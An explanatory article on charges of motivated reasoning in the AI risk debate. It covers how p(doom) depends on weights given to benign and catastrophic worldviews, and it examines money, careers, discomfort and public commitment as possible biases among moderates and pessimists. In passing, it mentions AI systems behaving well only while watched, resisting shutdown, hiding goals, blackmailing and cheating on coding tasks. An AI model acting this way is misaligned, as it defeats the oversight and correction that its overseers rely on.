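# Charges of motivated reasoning in how AI risk worldviews are weighted

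## How AI risk estimates depend on the weight given to rival worldviews

People who study advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to destroy humanity. Some think catastrophe is nearly certain on the present course, while others are quite worried but think things may well turn out fine. Many in each camp attribute the disagreement to the other side's motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach a particular conclusion steers a person's thinking, usually without their noticing. Most of these accusations concern the probability a person gives to views of the future in which AI goes well.

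People usually call someone's overall estimate of AI risk their p(doom). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Many people also count comparable permanent disasters, such as a lasting loss of human control, and this broader sense is more useful for this dispute. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%.

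Estimates from well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, at 10–20%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Some of the spread arises because many of these people give no time frame and mean different things by "doom", but these differences seem unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 99.9%.

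### The weighted average

Estimates of AI risk like Hinton's or Yudkowsky's usually come from a worldview, a connected set of assumptions about how AI will develop, and each worldview yields its own probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the route to disaster into a series of premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. His total was about 5% at first, and by May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%. He remarked that the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". In the same year Nate Soares, a long-standing pessimist, listed everything that must go right for humanity to survive, found each item unlikely, and put the probability of doom above 90%. Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, compares the two models and suspects that their structures are linked to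 their conclusions, since Carlsmith takes survival as the default and Soares takes disaster.

A benign worldview is one on which advanced AI probably does not cause catastrophe. On a catastrophic worldview it very probably does. Few people are wholly certain of either, so each worldview has a weight, the probability a person gives to its being the right one. With one worldview of each kind, the overall estimate is

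p = w × p(benign) + (1 − w) × p(catastrophic)

where w is the weight on the benign worldview, p(benign) is the risk of catastrophe if that worldview is right, and p(catastrophic) is the risk if the catastrophic one is. (With more than two worldviews the sum just gets longer, and the weights still add up to 100%.)

Suppose a moderate and a pessimist agree that the risk is 5% on the benign worldview and 95% on the catastrophic one. The moderate sets w, the weight on the benign worldview, at 40% and gets 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95, which is 59%. The pessimist sets w at 2% and gets 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95, which is 93%. Even if they agreed on every technical argument within each worldview, their estimates would still differ by 34 points, only because they chose different values of w.

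The estimate is much less sensitive to the exact risk on the benign worldview. If the moderate doubles that risk from 5% to 10%, the total rises from 59% to 61%. If the pessimist does the same, the total rises by 0.1 percentage points. Very high estimates require a very small w. Someone who accepts the 5% and thinks doom is certain on the catastrophic worldview can give the benign worldview a weight of at most about 1% to reach a p(doom) of 99%, and about 0.1% to reach Yampolskiy's 99.9%. A pessimist may reject the premise and say that no coherent worldview puts the risk as low as 5%. But that is close to giving such worldviews no weight, and a critic will ask the same question about it.

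The arithmetic is older than the quarrel over AI. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used it on assurances that particle colliders are safe. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure, they pointed out, holds only if the report's argument is sound. They wrote the full probability as

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound. Now grant a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues noted that the effect is symmetric: doubt about an argument pulls very high estimates down, just as it pushes very low ones up. They also thought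 it highly unlikely that anyone could get accurate values for the weights.

### Why evidence does not settle the weight

In principle, evidence should change the weight w by an amount that depends on its Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. The moderate's odds are 3 to 2 in favour of the catastrophic worldview and the pessimist's are 49 to 1, so evidence with a Bayes factor of about 33 would move the moderate to the pessimist's position. A bias that leads someone to overrate the arguments on one side multiplies the odds just as a real discovery would, and the person feels no difference.

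It is hard to find evidence with a known Bayes factor. Herd's example is the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. To update on it, a person has to judge how much likelier such a document is in a world where AI turns out well than in one where it turns out badly, and Herd calls any such judgement a pretty wild guess. Good behaviour in tests has the same problem, because it fits both a benign worldview and a catastrophic one in which capable systems learn to behave well while someone is watching. The final outcome would distinguish between the two, but people have to estimate the risk before then.

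So the weight w rests mostly on judgement, and no direct observation can show that a value of 2% or 40% is wrong. That is why people who disagree about it so readily ask what the other person wants to be true.

### Who the pessimists and moderates are

In this dispute, a pessimist thinks catastrophe is nearly certain on the present course and gives benign worldviews almost no weight. A moderate is worried about AI catastrophe but still gives benign worldviews substantial weight. These labels mark regions of a range with no natural border between them. With the example's figures of 5% and 95%, Christiano's estimate of 46% implies a weight on benign worldviews, w, of about 54%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, at 20%, which implies a w of about 83%. It lists Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, at above 80%, which implies a w below 17%, though it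 is debatable which label fits him.

Some people are too sceptical to count as moderates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun as putting the probability at effectively zero. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's view is close to LeCun's. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible.

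Only some moderates work for AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the estimate of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, at 10–25%. But Bengio is an academic, and his estimate is similar to theirs. Klainerman, also an academic, is far less worried than either of them. Anyone who attributes moderate views to salaries also has to explain why people without such salaries hold them.

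### Motivated reasoning in Kunda's account

The psychologist Ziva Kunda's account of motivated reasoning fits this dispute best. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) counted as a motive any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. She divided motives into accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it may be, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion.

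She argued that both kinds of goal work by changing which beliefs and rules of inference a person brings to a problem. Accuracy goals tend to make people more careful. In experiments she reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Directional goals bias how people search their memories. Someone who wants to believe in his own academic prospects recalls more of his successes than of his failures, and may construct a theory about why his personality suits him to study.

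Kunda also argued that motivated reasoning has limits. People try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. She borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe the result. People have reasons for their conclusion, often decent ones, but don't notice that they considered only some of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

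The need for a believable justification limits motivated reasoning a great deal when the evidence is plentiful and clear, but it probably does little to limit the choice of w. An intelligent person who knows the literature can build a respectable case for either 2% or 40%. Herd, who studied cognitive biases before he turned to AI alignment, expects bias to have more influence where there is less direct evidence, and puts forecasts of AI's effects in that category.

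Someone who sincerely cares only about the truth may still be biased about the weight w. People tend to judge research more harshly when it goes against their views, and Kunda described an experiment in which telling them to be objective and unbiased did not change this. The effect disappeared when the experimenters asked people to consider how they would have judged the same study if its results had gone the other way.

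### What motivated reasoning is not

Motivated reasoning changes what a person believes, so it is different from lying. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press to sound sensible, though he hears the same people express fear. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe. That would be a failure of candour, but it would not be evidence about how they formed their beliefs.

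Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. For example, a researcher who has expected doom for fifteen years but hopes to be wrong might still take a model's resistance to shutdown as proof that he is right, and dismiss its acceptance of shutdown as deception. Herd treats motivated reasoning as one of several causes of confirmation bias, and the two are hard to distinguish in practice. Kunda suggested that people may search their memory in the same lopsided way whether they are asking if the conclusion they want is true or if the one they expect is.

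People can also differ honestly in their starting assumptions. Two engineers with nothing to gain can read the same safety test and come away with different weights because one thinks of advanced AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and the other as the arrival of a more capable competitor. Critics in the 1970s argued that such differences could explain every supposed finding of motivated reasoning. Kunda thought that later experiments had answered them, but it is still hard for an outsider to tell whether a judgment reflects motive or prior assumptions. Unfamiliarity can also matter. Field found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and an expert who has never encountered the arguments for catastrophe may give them little weight without any motive for doing so.

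A selection effect occurs when a belief is common in a group because people who already held it joined, not because the group changed their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example from Harvard. Before the event began, attendees gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, against 16.2% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the organisers had also altered the question and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the survey. Selection can also lower estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. A company full of moderates, or a campaign full of pessimists, may have recruited people who already thought that way.

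### The two charges

Critics accuse moderates of choosing a high w because it is comfortable. It lets them keep a career in AI, stay on good terms with the people building it, and avoid the thought that their children will probably die of it. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* describes the mechanism: "People believe what sounds good to believe." Since no observation can refute a weight of 40%, the critics argue, moderates never have to find out that they chose it for comfort.

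Critics of the pessimists reply that when people have told the public for years that everyone will die, their reputations and most of their friendships depend on keeping w, the weight on the benign worldview, near zero. On this view, raising w even to 30% would amount to a public retraction, and they would lose their place among those who see themselves as the few willing to face the truth. The critics say these people therefore rebut each new reason for hope before weighing it, and so keep the most dramatic conclusion available.

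## The charge against moderates: money, careers and discomfort

Pessimists seldom claim that moderates privately expect doom and hide it for the money. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that cynical story in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the story, an engineer thinks everyone will probably die, decides that resigning would change nothing, and takes the six- or seven-figure salary while it lasts. Yudkowsky and Soares think the story has some truth but is exaggerated. They emphasize self-persuasion more. In their view, the people who really understood the danger never started AI companies, and those who did start them had found "some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine".

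Yudkowsky had already made a similar charge against safety researchers in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One entry describes bright-eyed young scientists who take on a hard problem, ignore the cynical veterans and learn better by failing. With AI, he argued, the first big failure kills everybody, so nobody survives to learn from it. In another entry, he wrote that almost all safety researchers choose "problems on which they can appear to succeed", and then publish and get funded. Such a researcher has a motive to believe that his methods can control advanced AI, and so to raise w, the weight on benign worldviews.

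Yudkowsky and Soares present much of this psychology as guesswork. It can persuade even people who cannot assess their main argument. The staff of Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, wrote that they were not comfortable judging whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but agreed that psychological factors were driving its builders recklessly forward.

### Money and career

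Someone who owns shares in an AI company has a motive to be optimistic about the future, mainly because of what a high estimate of the risk would oblige him to do. An employee who puts p(doom) at 93% can hardly avoid concluding that his company should stop, which would wipe out much of the value of his shares. At 20% he can argue that a careful company should stay in the race rather than leave it to careless ones. With the risks of 5% and 95% from the earlier example, lowering his estimate from 93% to 20% means raising w from 2% to 83%. He can do that without denying any fact, by finding the hopeful arguments more convincing than he otherwise would.

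Employees do not always act as this motive predicts. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A limit on every company would cost each company less than stopping alone, so signing the letter is weaker evidence of indifference to money than resigning. Many moderates own no such shares, so pessimists usually widen the charge to include funding, access and reputation.

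Yudkowsky's main example of the influence of funding is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for a good deal of AI safety research. In December 2025 he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* to invite corrections from insiders. He cited Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation, which gave a median date for transformative AI about 30 years away, and Carlsmith's, which originally put the risk at 5%. He believed that these views determined who got money, and that researchers either knew it was in their financial interest to agree or got grants because they already did. He had no estimate of how much each explanation contributed.

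People who had dealt with the foundation disagreed. A former grantee remembered asking a staff member for an opinion and being refused, because the foundation did not want grantees to adjust their beliefs to match its own. Another commenter thought that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than those reports gave, and recalled that many of the staff put the risk above 10%. These accounts make it less likely that the foundation simply bought low estimates, but they do not rule out deference. The former grantee agreed that some communities had deferred heavily to the foundation, but attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money, and also saw a lot of deference to Yudkowsky among his followers. Yudkowsky is not neutral either, since his institute sought grants from the same foundation.

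Access to companies probably influences moderates more through friendship than through payment. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research, accepted in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) that people who work with AI companies end up too friendly to them. But he argued that the work also improves a moderate's thinking, because company researchers are an informed and thoughtful audience, whereas campaigners mostly address people who know little about the subject. He did not present this as a strong reason to think moderates are right. One reader thought he had underrated the effect of friendliness, because the better you know people, the harder it is to believe that they are doing something terrible. Most benign worldviews rely on developers being fairly competent and well-meaning, so someone who likes the developers may raise w without learning anything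 about the technology.

Moderates may also be influenced by the wish to look reasonable. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some people in Silicon Valley use "doomer" almost as a slur, for the kind of person who would never have allowed the Industrial Revolution. Soares, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), urged people in AI policy to stop voicing their fears as if they were ashamed of them. Such shame changes what people say before it changes what they think, but it could eventually raise w, because someone who has told officials "10%" for years may come to remember the arguments for 10% better than the ones they kept to themselves. Yudkowsky also suspects that moderate circles admit people whose beliefs already sound moderate, in which case no one in them need have changed their views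 to fit in.

Some moderates work for safety teams and research non-profits that depend on people taking the danger seriously, so money should push their estimates up. It probably should not push them to 99%, because a grant for safety research looks like a waste if doom is nearly certain whatever the researchers find. The estimate that best supports such a career is high enough to make the research seem important but still leaves room for it to help. Moderates' estimates are roughly in that range, but an honest person with mixed evidence would also arrive there.

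### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith has described several of these pressures in his own case. In November 2025, after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, he left for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, and he published a long explanation of the decision. In it, he put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and wrote that everyone who works at Anthropic should face the chance that Anthropic causes the disaster. He thought he might do more good at Anthropic than outside it, but was not sure.

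He worried that he would come to rely on a large salary, and that owning shares would make him less inclined to push for anything that hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or the shares lost value, but he admitted that some risk of distortion would remain.

He also worried that an AI company might be an echo chamber, since people in general are "quite epistemically permeable" and absorb the beliefs of those around them. He had at least published many of his core views before joining, and he planned to keep in touch with people who saw things differently. But he would not rule out learning things that moved him closer to his new colleagues' views, because he did not think he had strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance.

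That seems fair, because people inside a company learn things that outsiders cannot. It also makes the charge very hard to test. If Carlsmith gives benign worldviews more weight in 2028 than he did in 2025, he may have discovered something about Claude, or he may have been influenced by three years among colleagues who believe in Claude. He might not be able to tell which. His earlier writing gives outsiders a record of his views at a known date to compare with his later ones, which few other employees have provided.

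He also settled beforehand what he would be free to say. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there. He can publish on anything else, including AI risk, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the company informally updated. He still expected some informal pressure, and said he would treat being unable to write what he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

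Some readers thought Carlsmith should have refused the shares. One argued that, as a basic precaution, anyone who helps judge whether an AI system is safe should not stand to lose a huge sum if it is judged unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it, though he noted that an employee on a cash salary may also be afraid to cause trouble. But he thought it was too much money to turn down casually, given what he could donate, his own security, his freedom to choose later work, and perhaps having children. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

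Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their shares to charity, thought the shares made very little difference to their views. This employee often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not remember the value of the shares ever coming to mind. A reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. This is a good objection, since Kunda's motivated reasoners do not notice what they are doing either. The employee conceded that outsiders need not believe the claim, but thought that colleagues, a stable high-status job and the feeling of being in the know were far stronger pressures. The employee guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as the shares do.

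If so, refusing equity would remove only a small part of the bias. Giving the equity away may not remove much either, because a donor wants the donation to be large. The same employee pointed out that colleagues with similar charitable aims together held vastly more stock than any one person, so an altruist at Anthropic would want the company to prosper even without owning a share. By that reasoning, safety organisations outside Anthropic that hope to receive the money have the same motive.

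### Discomfort and Bengio's admission

Someone with no financial stake can still want a benign worldview to be true, because otherwise his life's work may be helping to kill people. Yoshua Bengio described his own experience of this in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that for a long time he minimised his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his work might do harm. He said he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time.

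Bengio had described the same period three years earlier, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). After reading a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on losing control of AI, he understood the argument but went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries off and that people would enjoy large benefits long before any danger. He also thought it was too early to design safety mechanisms, since future systems would probably be quite unlike existing ones. These beliefs are all respectable parts of a benign worldview, and they also made it easier for him to continue his research.

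When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He wrote that accepting the implications was painful because most people want to see themselves as good, so they will brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

Few people have admitted to motivated reasoning about AI as plainly as Bengio, and he is best placed to know his own motives. But his 2026 letter is also a recruitment pitch. In it he asks safety-minded staff to leave the big AI companies, and he promotes LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. The story of how he once deceived himself could help that pitch by making readers distrust their own reasons for staying. Recruitment cannot fully explain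 the admission, because he was saying similar things before LawZero existed. In August 2023 he told TIME how hard it was to realise that work he had thought would benefit humanity might actually be catastrophic.

The two accounts differ in emphasis. In 2023 Bengio wrote a good deal about ordinary mistakes. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and it never occurred to him that some knowledge might be dangerous. By 2026 he described the period mostly as motivated reasoning. Both explanations may be true, but memory is an unreliable way to separate them, and a man who now regrets his old view may be inclined to blame his motives more than his evidence. Strong enough evidence also overcame whatever motive he had. He changed his mind within months of seeing a surprising new system, although he presumably loved his work as much in early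 2023 as he had before.

Bengio confessed to being influenced by love of his work and a wish to think well of himself. He did not mention money, so his case does little to support the charge about salaries and shares. It also does not directly show that moderates are biased. The view he now regrets was that catastrophe was too remote to worry about, and after giving it up he became a moderate, with an estimate of 20%. A pessimist who cites him has to argue that the same discomfort is still keeping his estimate down. Bengio did acknowledge in a 2023 essay that biases were probably still affecting his thinking. In the same essay he urged people with strong positions on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty, and said that expressing certainty of doom was incompatible with an open mind.

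People can also relieve discomfort without changing w. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and got on with their work, even though they thought there was a decent chance of everything spinning out of control. They avoided the discomfort by feeling less responsible, without lowering their estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives who discuss extinction calmly have never really imagined it happening to people they know. If people can hold a high estimate without being distressed by it, they have less need to talk themselves into a lower one.

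Moderates can reply more simply that an estimate of 10% to 30% is not comforting. If the two worldviews put the risk at 5% and 95%, that estimate implies a weight w of 94% to 72% on the lower-risk worldview, yet it still means that everyone they love may well die. Someone looking for reassurance would surely choose a lower estimate, such as 1%.

Even a motivated reasoner needs a justification, and someone who knows the literature may have none for putting the risk at 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares make nearly this point with the example of a first-time bridge contractor who ignores his engineers' warnings but admits to a 20% chance of running into problems. They write that such numbers sound like what people say when "they can't deny that there's some risk" but do not want to cause worry. A moderate's estimate could also be comforting because someone who puts the risk at 20% can call it appalling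 and still go on working as before. In an interview that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Dario Amodei went straight from his estimate of catastrophe to the 75–90% chance that "everything goes fine".

This rescues the charge but makes it much harder to refute. Pessimists could describe 5%, 20% or even 50% as the lowest figure a particular person could defend, so the figure alone is hardly evidence of a wish for comfort.

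### Optimism bias

Psychologists have long argued that most people underestimate the chance that bad things will happen to them. Tali Sharot and colleagues proposed that this happens because people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. In their standard experiment, volunteers estimate their own chance of a misfortune, such as card fraud, see how common it is among people like them, and then estimate again. Volunteers changed their estimates more when the statistic was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Someone who treated evidence about AI this way would end up with too high a w even if good and bad news arrived in equal amounts.

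In 2016 Punit Shah and colleagues argued that the finding was a statistical artefact. They analysed five experiments against the standard set by Bayes' theorem and found no evidence of optimistic updating. They also used simulations to show that the usual method can make an unbiased person look optimistic, for example by mislabelling good news as bad. Suppose a non-smoker thinks the average risk of a lung disease is 40% and his own is half that, 20%. He learns that the average is really 30%, which is good news, and sensibly lowers his own estimate to 15%. An experimenter who compares only his first estimate of 20% with the statistic of 30% will record the news as bad and conclude that he responded to it by becoming more hopeful.

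*How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) had already tried several definitions of good news, and the asymmetry for personal risks survived. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) replied to Shah and colleagues, calling their methods flawed and reporting three further tests that again found the asymmetry, for both positive and negative events. Another group of critics reported in 2022 that the asymmetry appeared even for neutral events. Since people have no reason to be optimistic about neutral events, this would have pointed strongly to an artefact, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) failed to replicate the finding.

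*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017) suggests how large the effect is. Its 27 volunteers revised their estimates by about 1 percentage point more after good news than after bad, while simulated reasoners who followed Bayes' theorem revised theirs by about 1 point more after bad news. Compared with the simulations, the volunteers revised too little in both cases, by 3.5 points after good news and 5.5 after bad. The bias about personal risks is therefore probably real, but it was small in this experiment. The volunteers also had a reliable statistic to compare themselves with, which nobody has for AI.

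A bias that nearly everyone shares cannot explain why moderates and pessimists disagree. It would inflate w in both camps, which would be a reason for everyone to worry somewhat more. The bias could explain the disagreement only if moderates were more optimistic by temperament than pessimists. People do seem to vary in this. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) draws on an earlier comparison of 15 patients with major depression and 14 healthy volunteers, in which the patients responded more to bad news than the volunteers did. Those groups are tiny, and nobody in them was forecasting the effects of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more specific reason to expect optimism among company founders, which is that people who overestimate their chances are more likely to start a company. That may well be true of executives, but it is little reason to think a moderate at a university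 is unusually optimistic.

It is also unclear whether the effect applies to risks that everyone shares. In Garrett and Sharot's 2014 experiments, volunteers who estimated how common a misfortune was in the population also updated asymmetrically, but their prior beliefs could explain this without optimism. Human extinction is hard to classify as either a personal or a population risk, because each person's risk is the same as everyone else's. People may show no bias if they treat it as a fact about the world, but may update optimistically if they picture their own death or their children's.

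The closest comparison may be an experiment on climate change by Cass Sunstein and colleagues, also from 2016. People who doubted that humans were warming the planet changed their temperature forecasts more after good news than after bad, while people firmly convinced of it changed theirs far more after bad news.

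## The charge against pessimists: identity, public commitment and drama

Critics suspect that pessimists about AI respond to news much as the convinced group in Sunstein's climate experiment did. They suggest that a pessimist may be defending what he has said in public, that his friends, standing and salary may depend on the belief, or that he may like dramatic conclusions. Each of these could lower w, the weight on benign worldviews, in a different way.

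### What the critics say

Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for many years, made a mild version of the charge in 2023. He thinks most fear of AI is really fear of the future. People worry that AIs will develop strange values and push them aside, but he argues that their own descendants would probably do much the same eventually, and few people worry about that. Someone who is disturbed by strangeness will call some futures catastrophic that a calmer person would only call different, and so will count fewer worldviews as benign. This may well explain some people's unease, but it explains little about the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI to kill everyone alive.

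In *Here's the exit*, Valentine, a writer on the forum LessWrong, told readers that some of them were using AI doom like a drug. He argued that the fear comes first, often from old distress unrelated to computers, and that the mind then finds a story big enough to justify it. He advised these readers to calm down before thinking about AI any further, which leaves open what they would conclude afterward.

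In a January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Dario Amodei warned against "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complained that during the alarm of 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, and that they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Those measures would have stopped his company's main work, so he also has a stake in the question.

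Other critics explain pessimism by the pessimists' personal motives. The commentator daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, argues that Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark mistook their growing fame for a sign that they were right, and now have to keep insisting on doom because their wealth and status depend on it. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, traces Yudkowsky's view to an obsession with death. Neither critic offers a way to check the explanation, and most of the many people who fear death put p(doom) far below 99%.

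### Untestable views and motivated ones

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the most detailed attack on the pessimists, hardly mentions motives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote it in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on behalf of Mechanize, their start-up, which hopes eventually to automate all valuable work. They called the book's method "more theology than science", arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares build long chains of abstract reasoning about ultra-powerful beings that do not exist, explain this reasoning through parables, and conclude that humanity must either solve alignment or go extinct, with no room for muddling through.

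Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is that nothing a present-day AI does could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its makers trained it to sound friendly, and that many hidden goals would produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everybody. Many goals could lead someone to share cookies, but nobody takes the poison theory seriously without specific evidence.

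This is an objection to a theory, and it could be right even if Yudkowsky and Soares had no motive. A cosmologist who believes in galaxies too distant for anyone to observe, for example, has an untestable belief but probably no motive for holding it. Untestability does make motivated reasoning easier, because on Kunda's account motivated reasoners need a justification, and a theory that fits every observation will always supply one. But critics have much the same freedom to interpret the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of AI misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues classified all six as human rather than alien, and as rare. People have at some time done almost everything bad, so it is hard to think of a misbehaviour that Barnett and colleagues could not have classified as human.

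Some readers of the essay were unconvinced for other reasons. One pointed out that a human with superhuman powers might also be a disaster, so human-like drives would not be very reassuring. Another defended arguing from logic, saying that some dangerous behaviour would appear only in systems more capable than today's.

A reviewer for Lawfare criticised the same book without making claims about its authors' psychology. The reviewer thought its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. If those questions are open, w should be well above zero. Critics then cite motives to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares keep it so low. They need separate evidence for those motives, because people can also be overconfident through ordinary error.

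In her Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel describes finding the pessimists' case alarming and compelling, then finding the case for AI as a normal technology compelling too. She could not hold both in mind at once, as with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. She concluded that each was a worldview whose assumptions, evidence and values interlock, so that a faulty part is hard to spot from outside. This diagnosis, which she applied to both camps, is subtler than the accusation of bad faith her title suggests. Soares told her he objected even to the word "risk", because he was so sure of the outcome. Her diagnosis suggests how a sincere pessimist might fail to raise w, by meeting the reasons for hope one at a time and answering each from inside the worldview it is supposed to challenge.

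### Defending a public position

Psychologists have tested what happens when people have to defend a position they have already taken. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 volunteers about four controversial issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some listed their thoughts about each issue before rating it on a set of scales, while others did the rating first.

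The experimenters also varied whom the volunteers expected to answer to. One group believed their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another person in a recorded conversation. Some of them were told nothing about that person's views, some that the person was consistently liberal, and others that the person was consistently conservative.

Two coders then scored the complexity of the listed thoughts from 1 to 7. A volunteer who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. One who felt that some crimes cried out for it, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3. The average scores were:

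| Expected listener | Thoughts listed first | Position taken first |
|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Person of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Taking a position made no real difference to how the anonymous volunteers thought, but it made a large difference among those who expected to face a stranger whose views they didn't know. In that group, people who had not yet taken a position thought in the most complex way of anyone, while those who had already taken one thought more simply than the anonymous volunteers. Tetlock and colleagues called this simpler thinking defensive bolstering, meaning that people put their effort into reasons why they were right and their critics were wrong.

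Suppose a pessimist has published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and will defend it on a podcast next week. He is in the right-hand column whenever he meets a new argument. If someone offers him a reason for hope, he will probably think of rebuttals before ways it might be correct. His w then stays the same, even if the argument should have doubled it, and he can honestly say that he considered the argument.

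The experiment is only loosely comparable to that podcast, though. The volunteers had made their commitments only a few minutes earlier, and the largest gap between the columns was two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. The scores also measure how people thought, not whether they were right, and someone can defend a correct opinion crudely. Twenty years of public commitment might have a much stronger effect. Or the veteran may give quick rebuttals because he thought carefully about the same objections in 2008.

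The same experiment is awkward for moderates, because volunteers who listed their thoughts before stating a position shifted towards the views of the listener they expected. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, they averaged about 5.5 before a liberal and 4.4 before a conservative, against 4.8 when anonymous. Those who had to state a position first did not shift significantly. Carlsmith published many of his views before he joined Anthropic. Judging by this result, that may have protected him from drifting towards his colleagues' views but made him more defensive about the views he had published.

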